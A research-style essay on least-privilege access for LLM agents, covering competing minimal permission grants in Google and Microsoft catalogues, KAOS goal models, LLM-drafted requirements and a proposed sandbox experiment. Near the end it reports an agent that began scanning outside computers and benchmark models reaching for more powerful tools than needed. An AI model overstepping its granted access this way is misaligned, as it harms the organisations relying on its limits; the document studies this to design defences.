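Google's lower rate fits with its finer-grained permissions. The tables show that the problem exists in services that agents use every day, but the percentages don't measure how often a deployed agent runs into it, because no agent performed the tasks and a real one rarely needs every operation on a resource. Many of the tasks also share the same conflict, so the 147 cases in the first row come from only 51 different sets of competing grants, and Google's 90 resource cases come from 24.

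In one of the Google cases, the task is to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. Either of two permissions is enough on its own, so each is a minimal set.

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods it allows | 286 | 565 |
| Services it reaches | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

The bigquery permission is narrower, but it lets the agent change data. The "read-only" permission reaches nearly three times as many services, mostly to read. Xu identifies changes mainly by the type of web request, so some of the 61 changes counted under the "read-only" permission may be misclassified. A company worried about sabotage would pick the "read-only" permission, while one worried about leaks would probably pick bigquery.

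Vendors could remove such conflicts by offering a permission that covers only the overlap between the two footprints, which would contain the task and be smaller than either. Between 41% and 67% of the conflicts that Xu found were neither a trade-off between reach and changes nor a choice between different services. Xu suggests that an intermediate permission within an existing area would be enough for these. The BigQuery case would need a permission that is both narrow and limited in what it can change, which few catalogues offer.

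### How much the choice matters

Xu compared each pair of competing grants on four measures of risk: how many operations the grant allows, how many of these change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it reaches any administrative functions. One grant was riskier on one measure but less risky on another in 28.7% of Google's 150 pairs, and in 23.4% and 15.7% of the pairs in Microsoft's two main modes.

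These figures also mean that in at least 70% of pairs, one grant is no worse than the other on any of the four measures and better on at least one. A company that cares only about these measures can choose that grant. It has to trade one measure against another only in the remaining pairs, as with BigQuery.

The wrong choice can give an agent far more access than another minimal grant would, though. Editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel requires a grant that covers either 6 operations or 265, and both are minimal. For managing Firebase projects, Google's tables include one minimal grant with 248 operations and another with 12,247. These are extreme cases, and the median ratio between the widest and narrowest minimal grant was 2.0 for Google and between 3 and 4 for Microsoft's main modes.

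Privilege scales, which give each permission a single level, often hide the difference. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. A company can let an application list and create certain permission grants with a permission that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11, and Microsoft rates both at level 4. In the two main modes, 67.4% and 74.4% of competing grants tie on this scale. But the scale is coarse in general, since about 61% of pairs in which one grant contains the other also tie. Google publishes no levels, so Xu applied a reconstruction of the five-step ladder from FORTIS, a benchmark for excessive agent privileges, and 90.7–98.7% of Google's pairs tied.

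### What language models chose

Xu also had six frontier models, each from a different vendor, choose between grants. In each of 1,708 decisions, a model received a Microsoft task and a shuffled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and had to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. The models picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. But they picked the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time, and in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on one. No preference among the four measures could justify those picks, yet a benchmark that checks only for minimality would count nearly all of them as correct.

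In a separate test that offered only minimal grants, the models chose the narrowest in 54.6% of cases when they saw just the permissions' names, and in 79.9% when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. When Xu repeated a choice five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 73.7% of cases.

Choosing from a list of sufficient grants is much easier than writing a policy from scratch, which leading models did poorly in the test by Yan and colleagues. So these results are weak evidence of what an agent would request on its own. But they suggest that ordinary software should list the minimal grants and discard any that are worse than another in every respect, before a model or person chooses.

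Xu recommends showing the remaining alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which is reasonable if the approver sees the numbers and has time to think. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, so a company shouldn't expect much from a prompt that asks people to compare two permission names. It would do better to set a written rule once that says whether it prefers narrow reach or fewer changes.

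### Goal models add more alternatives

Xu holds the task fixed. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, note that an agent can often complete a task by different plans, which may require different resources. The access it needs may therefore have no single minimum, even before anyone looks at a permission table. They also note that the access needed can change when the same agent enters a new phase of the work.

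In a goal model, these plans appear as OR-refinements. The invoice job has at least three of them: how to notify suppliers, where to find their contact addresses, and who deals with a refused payment. With two options each, they allow up to eight versions of the job, and each version may have several minimal grants.

The version with the smallest footprint is the one in which the clerk does everything and the AI agent needs no access. That version is useless to a company that wants the agent to do the job, so "smallest" is only meaningful given some preference about speed, cost or convenience.

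In the 2001 survey of goal-oriented methods, van Lamsweerde called the choice between alternatives "by and large an open problem". Van Lamsweerde's later *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* describes a way to make this choice with soft goals. The analyst gives each soft goal a weight, scores every option against it from 0 to 1, and adds up the weighted scores. In the paper's example, a meeting scheduler can find out when people are free by emailing them or by reading their electronic calendars. Accuracy has a weight of 0.5, speed 0.3, and two minor criteria 0.1 each. Email scores 0.73 and calendars 0.55, mainly because people know their own plans better than their calendars show.

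The two options require very different access, since one scheduler reads replies and the other reads everybody's calendar. Yet none of the four criteria concerns access, and the result depends on the weights. If speed gets 0.5 and accuracy 0.3, the option that reads calendars scores higher, 0.67 to 0.65, so the weight on speed leads to the scheduler being given access to all of them.

An analyst can include access as a criterion. Van Lamsweerde's formula for a score is

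score = 1 − |target − value| / maximum acceptable value.

For BigQuery, suppose the company's target is zero methods allowed and zero methods that change something, and it would accept at most 1,000 of the first and 200 of the second. These limits are invented.

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Score for methods allowed | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Score for methods that change something | 0.28 | 0.70 |
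| Total with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Total with 70% of the weight on methods allowed | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The limits matter as much as the weights. If the company accepted 500 methods that change something instead of 200, the bigquery permission would rank first even with equal weights.

### Whose preferences count

Customers can set the preferences instead of the company, as in *Hierarchical Hippocratic Databases with Minimal Disclosure for Virtual Organizations* (Massacci, Mylopoulos and Zannone, 2006). Its example is an online bookshop that can report order status by email or text message and deliver by courier or post. Each customer assigns a privacy penalty to every piece of personal data and to every company that might receive it. Software then searches the shop's goal tree for the way to complete the order with the lowest total penalty, and uses the result to derive a table of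 who may read which data.

With the shop's default penalties of 7 for the email address and 2 for the mobile number, the shop sends text messages and uses a courier. Alice, a customer, sets 4 for her email address and 20 for her mobile number, and rules out couriers. Under her table, the shop can read her email address but not her mobile number, and only the post office delivers. The default table and Alice's table are both minimal, each for a different set of preferences. The older design that the paper improves on used one table for everybody, so the shop collected both the mobile number and the email address although either was enough.

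How the software adds up penalties affects which option has the lowest total penalty and how hard that option is to find. Finding it is NP-hard if a piece of data counts once however many subgoals use it, but there is a fast algorithm if every use counts. Massacci and colleagues count every use, and in an earlier version of their work, *Minimal Disclosure in Hierarchical Hippocratic Databases with Delegation*, they argue that data is more likely to leak the more often companies use it.

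That argument is weaker for a single AI agent. Suppose two goals could both use a supplier's email address, with a penalty of 3, or one could use a phone number and the other a postal address, with a penalty of 2 each. Counting every use gives a total penalty of 6 for the email address and 4 for the alternative. But an agent that may already read the email address gains no new access when a second goal uses it, so its penalty should be counted once, giving 3 against 4. The company should therefore use the harder version, which counts each item once, when deciding access. The goal model of one job is usually small enough to try every combination.

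### Do stated preferences settle the choice?

Weights settle the choice only for people who accept them. A security officer who cares about leaks and a manager who cares about speed can fill in the same table and get different answers, and nothing in the goal model shows that either is wrong. The weights therefore record a decision that somebody had to make anyway. Role mining has the same limit. In *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining*, Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2024) have administrators choose between having few roles and staying close to the permissions people already hold.

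The record is still useful because the scores are partly facts that someone can check, such as how many methods a permission allows or how long people take to answer an email. Only the weights and limits are preferences. Trying a few different weights shows whether the disagreement changes the result, and often the same option scores highest under all of them. Van Lamsweerde treats "no disclosure of sensitive information" as an ordinary goal that an option either meets or doesn't, so the company can rule out an option that fails it before scoring, however convenient it is.

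### What each approach has to concede

Supporters of goal models can still argue that the derived interface is unique once the goals are fixed. But this interface consists of variables, and the company has to implement it with permissions that somebody else defined, as in the example of the bank's A, B and C. The method therefore yields a smallest grant only for one goal model and one catalogue, after people have chosen between the alternatives. A wrapper tool that offers exactly the operation the AI agent needs can restore a single answer for the agent, but people still face the same choice when they select the wrapper's own credential.

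Harm analysis can break ties between smallest grants. If the company has ruled out any change to its BigQuery data, it can reject a grant that allows one. But just as there may be no single smallest grant that is enough for the task, there may be no single largest grant that is safe. When reading private notes and sending email are dangerous only together, the company can remove either permission. That leaves two largest safe grants, neither of which contains the other, and someone has to decide which function to give up.

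Software that computes permissions from a task or plan always returns an answer, so it is easy to overlook that other sets might also have sufficed. An integer program, for example, returns whichever grant scores best under its objective function. Noyan concludes that a company can compute "the permission set" when it assigns the work, though there may be more than one. A test that labels each task with one correct set counts any other sufficient set as a mistake. This may rarely matter with only 15 broad permissions, but it would with Microsoft's 919.

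When testers remove one permission at a time, the order of removal can change the result. For example, an agent might have permissions A, B and C and be able to complete its task with either C alone or A and B together. If the tester removes C first, the agent needs both A and B. If the tester removes A first, B is also unnecessary, and only C remains. Both results are correct, but a tester who ran only one of these trials would report the remaining permissions as necessary. Testers should therefore repeat the trial in several orders before concluding that a task needs a particular permission.

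The evidence is most reassuring for staged access. Xu built 23,448 artificial workflows from Google's methods and added permissions one step at a time. Taking the narrowest option at each step led to a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases, and even taking the widest minimal option exceeded a minimal grant in only 5.5%. So granting access in stages seems to add little excess, at least with Google's finely divided permissions. But there is still a choice to make at each step. In the scheme of Parkinson and colleagues, writing is weighted three times as heavily as reading, and that ratio is also a preference.

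### What data from real work would show

Nobody knows how often deployed agents face such a choice, and Xu notes that no public record shows how often agents need each operation. A company could measure the rate for its own agents by sampling real tasks, establishing which operations each one needs, and running the uniqueness check against the services' published tables. Logs alone can't establish which operations a task needs, because they record only which ones the agent used. About 1,000 tasks would be enough to estimate a rate near 3% to within roughly one percentage point.

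Counting the tasks that have several minimal grants would be less useful than measuring how often those grants differ on a risk the company cares about and whether two people, choosing independently, pick the same one. If real tasks mostly consist of reading and sending mail, and the rare conflicts have an obvious best choice, a default rule would be enough. If they mostly resemble the BigQuery case and reviewers disagree, the company needs a stated policy for choosing, and the vendor can use the conflicts as a list of permissions worth adding.

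## Whether an open-ended task can be written down as goals

The invoice job is easy to write as goals because everyone at the company knows what it involves and when it is done. Many requests to AI agents are vaguer. Suppose the company needs a new packaging supplier, and the head of purchasing tells an agent to "research vendors, compare them, and begin outreach where appropriate". This is an open-ended task, meaning that nobody knows all its steps, resources or success conditions when the agent starts. If an analyst can't turn it into goals, there is no set of needed operations from which to derive any grant.

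### Refining the vendor task

The natural split has three subgoals: the agent lists vendors, compares them, and writes to some of them. If Suitable(v) means that vendor v could supply the packaging, the first subgoal is something like

Requested ∧ Suitable(v) ⇒ ◊≤5d Listed(v).

No agent can realize this goal, even with more permissions, because it would have to know about every suitable vendor, including those without a website. The analyst can weaken the goal to require a list, within five days, of at least ten vendors that make cardboard boxes and deliver to the company's country. This version is testable, but a list of ten poor vendors would pass and a list of eight excellent ones would fail. The company wants a good list, which is a soft goal that no testable substitute fully captures.

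The comparison seems easier, since it could end with a table of each vendor's price, delivery time and minimum order. But many vendors quote prices only on request, so the agent has to write to them to complete the table, and it isn't supposed to write to anyone until it has compared them. The analyst can solve this by separating requests for prices from the later approach to the chosen vendors. However, the company may only discover that it needs this split after someone has looked at a few vendors' websites.

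The outreach goals have the same form as the payment goals:

- Appropriate(v) ⇒ ◊≤2d Contacted(v)
- @Contacted(v) ⇒ •Appropriate(v)

In the invoice job, Payable(i) was short for three conditions on database fields, but nobody has written down the conditions behind Appropriate(v). The head of purchasing might recognise an inappropriate vendor, such as a competitor's subsidiary or a firm the company once sued, without being able to list every such case in advance. The simplest fix is a yes/no field that the head of purchasing sets for each vendor. This makes the goal realizable with very little access, but the head of purchasing then has to make the judgement that the agent was supposed to take over.

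The agent also has to read pages whose addresses nobody knows yet. Nobody knew which invoices would fall due either, and the formulas handled this with a variable that ranges over all invoices. Those invoices are all in one database, whereas facts about vendors could be on any website, in a trade directory that requires a login, or in the company's old emails. An analyst can likewise write a goal about "every page that describes a vendor", but the agent must then be able to read most of the web.

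Obstacles are harder to find too, because a list of them is only as complete as the analysts' knowledge of the domain. The finance department has years of experience with failed payments. For vendor research, an analyst would probably think of fake websites and outdated prices, but perhaps not of a directory that charges a fee for each enquiry.

Finally, the available tools are broad. A browser that can open any page can usually also submit forms, including ones that place an order or accept a contract. A shell, which runs typed commands, can read files, start other programs and connect to the network. The goals might only require reading product pages, but if the browser is the only tool that can do this, the smallest grant includes everything the browser can do. The company could build a narrower tool that returns a page's text and can't submit forms. Even this tool could leak data, because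 an agent can put private information into the web address it requests.

| | Invoice job | Vendor research |
|---|---|---|
| Success condition | every payable invoice has an order | a good list, a fair comparison, appropriate messages |
| What the agent must read | six known items | whatever turns out to matter |
| Obstacles | mostly familiar from past payments | partly unknown until the agent finds the vendors |
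| Tools | a wrapper for each operation | a browser, perhaps a shell |

### When to stop splitting

Under KAOS, the analyst stops splitting a goal once one agent can be responsible for it. For ordinary software, this rule produces detailed goals because each component can see and change very little. But an AI agent with a browser, a shell and the company's email can see and change nearly everything that vendor research might involve. Once "the comparison table is complete within five days" is precise enough to test, such an agent may be able to realize it without further splitting. The analyst would then stop without learning which of those tools the agent needs. If the analyst assumes more general tools at the start, the splitting ends sooner and narrows access less.

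Two changes would help, though nobody seems to have tested either. The analyst could start with an agent that has no tools and add only what a goal requires. The analyst could also keep splitting as long as another split might shorten the list of what the agent reads and writes. For example, price requests are worth separating from the later approach because they can use a fixed template, so the agent doesn't need to know the company's budget at that stage. The splitting isn't guaranteed to end, because someone may always think of a better split, so in practice the analyst would stop when the remaining access seems harmless enough.

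### What happened when people built goal models

*Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of applying KAOS to a vague problem. The team used the method to design a machine-learning system that helps a British law enforcement agency identify suspects in online child sexual abuse.

Two researchers independently derived goals from notes of interviews with eleven investigators. Their goals matched in 429 cases, and another 474 required discussion. Agreement was only moderate for the first three interviews but improved once the researchers had settled on terms and a format. They ended up with 557 different goals, of which 203 were assumptions about people and surroundings. After further discussion, the team kept 30 goals for the prototype and assigned 15 to machine-learning models, 13 to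 ordinary software and two to investigators.

Refinement often stalled on phrases such as "high harm", which investigators understood differently. The team made progress by matching the concepts in the goals to the hundreds of codes for behaviour and language it had used to label extracts from chats and forums. When a concept had no code, the team added one, asked for more data or changed the goal. It also had trouble choosing how finely to split the goals. Very narrow goals had too few examples to train a model on, while broad ones produced mixed data that was hard for models to learn from and for investigators to trust. Alrajeh and colleagues call this the "granularity gap".

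The concepts in the goals required only 106 of the 636 behavioural codes and 59 of the 173 linguistic ones. The goals narrowed down which information mattered, but only after people had examined a great deal that didn't. This suggests a similar order for the vendor task, in which a buyer, or an agent that holds no private data and can't contact anyone, explores first and the analyst then writes the goals.

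The team also found a way to test goals that have no clear yes-or-no condition. For the machine-learning models, it set thresholds such as a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.85. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that get flagged. A company could similarly require the agent's list to include 85% of the vendors that an experienced buyer would have listed. Checking this would require some lists made by buyers, so the approach suits research the company does repeatedly.

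This is one team's experience at one agency, and the team didn't compare its method with any other. The system classifies text and doesn't choose its own actions, and nobody derived permissions from the model. The experience does show that a skilled team can write a vague problem as goals, though it took a long project that began in late 2020.

Beginners can learn the notation much faster. Batista, Lima and Conte (2024) taught KAOS to 34 software engineering students who had never used a goal-oriented method, as described in *Teaching Requirements Engineering for AI*. After a lecture and a practice session, the students had about 100 minutes to write requirements for an AI system from a one-paragraph description. Thirty (88%) applied the method correctly or with minor faults.

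Some students didn't know when to stop refining goals. One complained of "the lack of a well-established stopping criterion", and another reported starting from very vague goals and reaching a point where it was unclear how to turn them into a requirement. KAOS does have a stopping criterion, so the short course may be partly to blame. But the students were also working from a single paragraph, which is about as much as a company usually gives an AI agent.

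Batista and colleagues then checked what the 30 successful students had covered.

| Item | Students who covered it |
|---|---|
| what the user expects from the system | 100% |
| privacy when the system collects feedback | 50% |
| which errors might occur | 43% |
| when and how users should take control | 33% |
| all potential users | 20% |

The students were good at writing down what the system is for and poor at writing down the parts that limit it. If a company derived an agent's access from goal models like these, the agent would probably get what it needs for the normal case, but the goal models would lack many of the goals that forbid something. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show whether the students would have done better or worse with another method.

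### Goal models written by language models

Spending days building a goal model is impractical for a request typed in seconds. A language model could write one much faster. *Evaluating LLM-Based Goal Extraction in Requirements Engineering* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4 as the writer and Llama 3.3 70B as a critic that scored each answer out of ten. If the score was below 8.5, GPT-4 tried again using the critic's comments, for at most three rounds.

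The prompts took GPT-4 through the work in stages:

1. Extract the types of end user from a description of the software. If the description doesn't mention any, infer them from similar software.
2. For each type of user, write high-level goals that explain why the system should exist.
3. Split these into low-level goals, each of which should correspond to a single action that the user takes with the software.

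Arnaudo and colleagues ran the pipeline on four projects, including the London Ambulance Service, and compared the goals it generated with reference lists that three of the researchers had written. Both the generated and reference lists had to contain only functional goals, meaning things the software should do. A program paired each generated goal with the most similar reference goal and scored how close the two were in meaning. Prompts without worked examples produced the best results.

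| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of user | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| High-level goals | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Low-level goals | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The low recall for low-level goals matters most for access, because these goals are closest to operations. If one is missing, the agent lacks the corresponding permission and gets stuck. Without the critic, recall for these goals was no higher than 0.40. Arnaudo and colleagues conclude that the pipeline can speed up an analyst's work but can't replace the analyst. The models are old, so a current one would probably score higher. But a better model wouldn't fix the restriction to functional goals, which probably leaves out most of the privacy and security goals that limit an agent.

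The scores also depend on how finely the reference lists divide a system. With worked examples in the prompt, precision for the ambulance service's high-level goals was 0.21. The reference list had two such goals and, judging by the scores, GPT-4 wrote about seven. Some of the extra five may be good goals that the people who wrote the list would have placed at another level. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's analysis of the same service has nine kinds of responsible agent, while this reference list has four types of user. If experts produce such different models of a well-documented system, there is no single correct goal model of vendor research for a language model to find.

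Arnaudo and colleagues also tried linking goals to operations. For example, the pipeline linked "register a new hospital" to the operation that inserts a hospital record. They reviewed a few of these links by hand and found them sound, but treated this step as exploratory and didn't score it.

Language models can also make a goal look more settled than it is. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) asked language models for systems engineering documents, including one that should only state needs and define the scope of a problem. The models tended to go straight to detailed requirements, with precise temperature limits that weren't based on any standard or analysis. For the vendor task, a model might interpret "compare" as getting three quotes from each of five vendors within 14 days. An analyst could derive a neat access list from those numbers even though nobody had chosen them.

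Work on using language models to find obstacles is most advanced in robotics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARGOS* that the usual hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions, which a household robot that takes spoken or written requests doesn't have. Their system extracts the risk factors from a request, looks up their physical properties in an expert-written rule base, and uses a language model to infer how these properties could combine to cause harm. For a request to deliver hot soup while a child is playing, the model identified that an emergency stop could spill the soup over the child. The resulting safety requirement limits how hard the robot brakes when it carries something hot.

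The system generated 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting situations. Three people rated 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. On average, they gave ARGOS 7.3 out of 10 for finding rare risks, compared with 6.4 for a plain prompt and 5.3 for a prompt that made the model reason through the physics step by step. They found the step-by-step answers repetitive and called some of them "Correct Nonsense". A language model acting as judge rated the step-by-step answers higher than the plain ones, so a company shouldn't rely on one model to check another's list of obstacles.

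These ratings measure the quality of the listed hazards but give little information about which hazards are missing. The rule base also serves the same purpose as domain properties in KAOS, and the system can use only the properties that someone has entered. An analyst could write a similar rule base for office work, with entries such as "a web page can contain instructions" and "submitting a form can create a contract". The entries would apply to many requests, so this is a promising way to reduce the analysis needed for each one, but nobody seems to have tried it.

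### Requirements models made for AI agents

Some researchers think goal models have to change. *4D-ARE* (2026), for instance, argues that engineers should adapt goal-oriented methods to LLM agents. Two adaptations from 2026 deal directly with what an agent is allowed to do.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) starts from i*, a goal-modelling language that represents actors, their goals and how they depend on each other. Security and cost affect many parts of an agent, so developers tend to scatter the code for them. Yu uses the goal model to find these concerns and puts each into an "aspect", a piece of code that developers write once and attach wherever they need it. The paper offers 12 patterns for this, including a sandbox that checks every tool call against lists of allowed folders, commands and web domains.

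Yu tested the approach on the source code of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework. Security checks appeared in 104 of its 200 files, and the code that keeps the agent inside its permitted folders existed in three different versions. In a small reconstruction of the framework's rate limits, one aspect replaced about 195 lines of scattered code with eight. This is decent evidence that aspects make enforcement tidier. But no agent carried out a task in the test, and a developer has to fill in the sandbox's lists by hand. The goal model contains a task called "define allowed paths", which is the problem a derivation is supposed to solve.

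Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, takes on vague requests more directly. The starting point is a formula from an older requirements method:

S, K ⊢ R.

The specification S of what the software does, together with knowledge K about the world, must imply the requirement R. Park argues that nobody can settle S in advance for an AI agent, because a request like "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week" is incomplete. Instead, the agent works out a specification at run time from the request and its context, such as travel rules and the user's past choices. It then acts, checks the result, adds what it learned to K, and repeats.

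A person still sets the agent's limits beforehand in a "job description" that covers its mission, the systems it works with, its authority, its information sources and how someone will check the result. The travel agent may make temporary bookings and submit draft payments within the company's limits. It may not break travel policy, for example by booking business class without authorisation. Tickets arriving by email confirm the bookings, and the user approves the final itinerary.

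This form would suit vendor research quite well. But Park only works through two scenarios on paper, the travel agent and one that supervises factory equipment, and asks for partners to test the framework. Park also writes that the specification and the growing knowledge imply R in the limit, and treats this as proof that the agent reaches R. But this is the hoped-for result, and Park doesn't derive it. An agent that misreads a web page and stores the mistake as knowledge could move further from R with each round. A person also writes the agent's authority into the job description by hand, so the framework can be used to record the agent's access but not to calculate it.

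### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have derived an LLM agent's permissions from a goal model and then measured whether they were sufficient and how much of the access was unnecessary. This is the most important gap in the evidence for the goal-based method, and it applies equally to regular and open-ended tasks.

Iyer and Babu probably come closest. Their software looks for a chain of tools that makes a given set of facts true. But someone has to supply those facts, and no tool's contract lists "the comparison is fair" as a result. The other work covers different parts of the problem.

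| Work | Starts from goals | Derives access | Tests whether access is sufficient and what is surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and Babu | yes, as a ready-made set of facts | yes | partly, through task completion and exposure to risky tools |
| Arnaudo and colleagues | yes | a few examples | no |
| Yu | yes | no, a developer sets the limits | no |
| Park | yes, as a mission | no, a person sets the limits | no |
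| Yan and colleagues | no | yes, by asking a model | yes |

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes deriving a requirement from enforcing one someone has already supplied. Much of the testing so far has covered enforcement, which is easier to score because the correct answer is given.

### What a partial model still settles

Defenders of goal models can accept these objections and still recommend writing down the known part of the task. For vendor research, that part is larger than it first seems.

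| | What the company can settle now | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | one comparison file, and messages only to vendors that the head of purchasing has approved | how good the comparison and messages are |
| Reading inside the company | the packaging specification and the list of current suppliers | old emails, if a past supplier becomes relevant |
| Reading outside | public pages, through a tool that can't submit forms | which pages |
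| Forbidden | payments, contracts, all other company files | harms that nobody has thought of |

In an open-ended research task, most of the uncertainty is about what the agent will need to read. It may need almost any public page, but it only has to write one file and a few messages. If it holds nothing private while it reads, an attacker who controls a page has little to steal and few ways to do damage. A company can therefore get much of the method's benefit without knowing how the research will go.

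The model also lists the assumptions, such as that the head of purchasing will check that each vendor exists before approving it. People can more easily question whether an assumption is realistic when it is listed than when it is buried in a prompt.

How far does this reply go? Let N be the operations that the written goals need, F the operations that they forbid, and T the operations that the task really needs. If the written goals are correct, then

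N ⊆ T and T ∩ F = ∅.

The partial model gives a lower and an upper limit on the right access. An operation that serves no goal in a complete model is surplus, but if the model is partial, the operation might serve a goal that nobody has written down yet. A partial model can therefore justify a permission but can't show that one is unnecessary. In the invoice job, few operations lie between the two limits. In vendor research, reading most of the web lies between them, and the company has to decide about it some other way, for example by granting access in stages.

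The reply is weaker when the changes a task requires are open-ended too. A coding assistant that fixes a failing build may have to use a shell to change unanticipated files in repositories nobody has named. The company can still forbid some actions, such as publishing private code. But N may be little more than "read the error message", so it isn't a very useful lower limit.

### An experiment that would decide it

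The dispute is about measurable things, so a fairly ordinary experiment could settle most of it. Researchers could collect 60 real tasks, 20 as regular as the invoices, 20 as open as vendor research and 20 in between, and rebuild them in a sandbox with simulated services and websites. An AI agent would attempt each task ten times with each of five grants:

- full access
- a list that an experienced administrator writes in ten minutes
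- permissions that software computes from the agent's plan
- permissions that trained analysts derive from a goal model
- permissions from a goal model that a current language model drafts and an analyst corrects

The most important comparison is with the administrator's list. Nearly any restriction looks good compared with full access, and the goal model is worth the effort only if it does better than a quick guess.

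Parkinson and colleagues note that the authority someone estimates for a task can be too narrow or too broad, so the researchers should measure both errors. To check whether a grant is too narrow, they would compare the agent's completion rate with its rate under full access, which separates failures caused by missing permissions from failures on tasks the agent can't do anyway. To check whether it is too broad, they would remove permissions one at a time, in several orders and with repeated runs, and count how many operations the grant allows beyond the closest minimal grant they find. Surapani and colleagues would also want to know whether the grants work with a company's existing identity systems and whether the records remain good enough for an audit.

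The people who judge success must not have seen the goal models. If the analysts defined a good vendor list as ten names and the test counted names, their grant would pass too easily. Experienced buyers could rate the lists without knowing which grant the agent had. The researchers should also plant obstacles that the analysts don't know about, such as a fake vendor, a page with hidden instructions and a directory that charges for enquiries.

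Two teams of analysts should model each task independently. If their access lists for the same open-ended task differ greatly and both work, the lists depend largely on the analysts' choices. The lists might still be safe and useful, but saying that they follow from the task would be misleading.

The defenders would be right if the analysts' grants let the agent finish nearly as many of the 20 open-ended tasks as full access did, with clearly less surplus than the administrator's list. If the analysts beat the administrator only on the regular tasks, companies should use the method only for those. The 3,000 runs would take less than a day in a sandbox as fast as the one Luo and colleagues used. But at one day per task, the two teams of analysts would need 120 team-days in total, which may be why nobody has run the experiment.

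## Whether a language-model agent keeps to the goals assigned to it

Even if the company has the right goals and exactly the right access list, the invoice agent can still pay nothing on Friday or send a supplier a message that nobody would have approved. The realizability theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is only about what some program could do.

### What responsibility requires

KAOS has a separate rule for the agent that actually does the job. As Letier and van Lamsweerde state it, if an agent ag is responsible for a goal G, then

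RUN(ag) ⊆ HIST(G).

Every run the agent can produce must be one the goal permits. Unlike realizability, this rule lets the agent be stricter than the goal, because an agent with several goals usually has to be stricter than any one of them requires.

Ordinary software can sometimes meet this condition. For example, a programmer can read the few dozen lines of the pay_invoice wrapper and check each path through them. But a language model computes its next call from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can practically check that call for every text the agent might read. The model also gives each possible next word a probability, and the host program usually draws one at random, so a possible run can include a very unlikely bad call. Turning off the randomness makes the agent more repeatable but doesn't show how it will respond to texts nobody has tried.

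Testing can only show that mistakes are rare. If the agent makes no mistake in 3,000 independent test payments, its true error rate could still be about one in 1,000, because an agent with that error rate would pass the test 5% of the time. At 100 invoices a week, that would be about five wrong payments a year. The one-in-1,000 limit applies only to work that resembles the tests, and a forger will look for text that is unlike them.

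If an agent's tools accept only calls that keep a goal, every run keeps that goal, whatever the model does. The pay_invoice wrapper achieves this for "wrong invoice paid", but it can't for "payment ordered", because the model can always do nothing.

### The critics' case

*4D-ARE*, published in January 2026 by two researchers at Tencent, makes three objections to the older goal methods. First, these methods assume that agents behave consistently, but LLM agents are probabilistic. Second, they treat obstacles as exceptions, although rules about what an LLM agent must not do need to be primary constraints. Third, they produce specifications for code, whereas developers configure LLM agents through prompts.

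The first objection is the most serious, but KAOS has never assumed that every responsible agent is reliable. In van Lamsweerde's railway example, stopping trains at a stop signal depends on the driver, so the analysis adds regular checks that the driver is responsive. The second objection overlooks KAOS's Avoid goals, which are such rules. The third matters for writing instructions but much less for access, since a bank checks the agent's credential and never sees its prompt. *4D-ARE* puts its list of forbidden actions in the prompt, where the model may not follow it. Its evidence is one pilot at a bank, which the paper calls preliminary.

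Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, base a similar criticism on interviews with 36 people who build such agents. They point out that KAOS and a related method, Tropos, assume rational agents whose reasoning an engineer has written by hand. But prompts and tool descriptions shape an LLM agent's behaviour, and the agent chooses its tools as it runs. The teams they interviewed therefore tended to discover requirements by repeatedly deciding roughly what they needed, building an agent, watching what it did and revising what they asked for. Cannavale and colleagues call their account of this process BARD (Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery).

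In one case, an agent whose job was to analyse logs took its "analyst" role too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside computers. The interviewee proposed drastically rewriting the prompt. Nobody had foreseen this behaviour, which supports the critics. But a company that derived access from the goal of explaining the logs would have prevented the scans without foreseeing them, because it would have given the agent the logs and no network connection.

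The interviews also include a counterexample, a small, well-defined project whose first written requirements turned out to be "pretty spot on". The study describes how teams say they work, but doesn't test whether the loop produces safer agents than a goal model would.

### What models do when a weaker tool is enough

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether models with more access than they need refrain from using the excess. ToolPrivBench, from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, has 544 scenarios. Each offers three weaker and three more powerful tools, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The first call to a weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns.

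Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones in over 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Failures drove some of this. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful tasks, cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, though Qwen3-8B still used such tools in 27.0% of scenarios afterwards.

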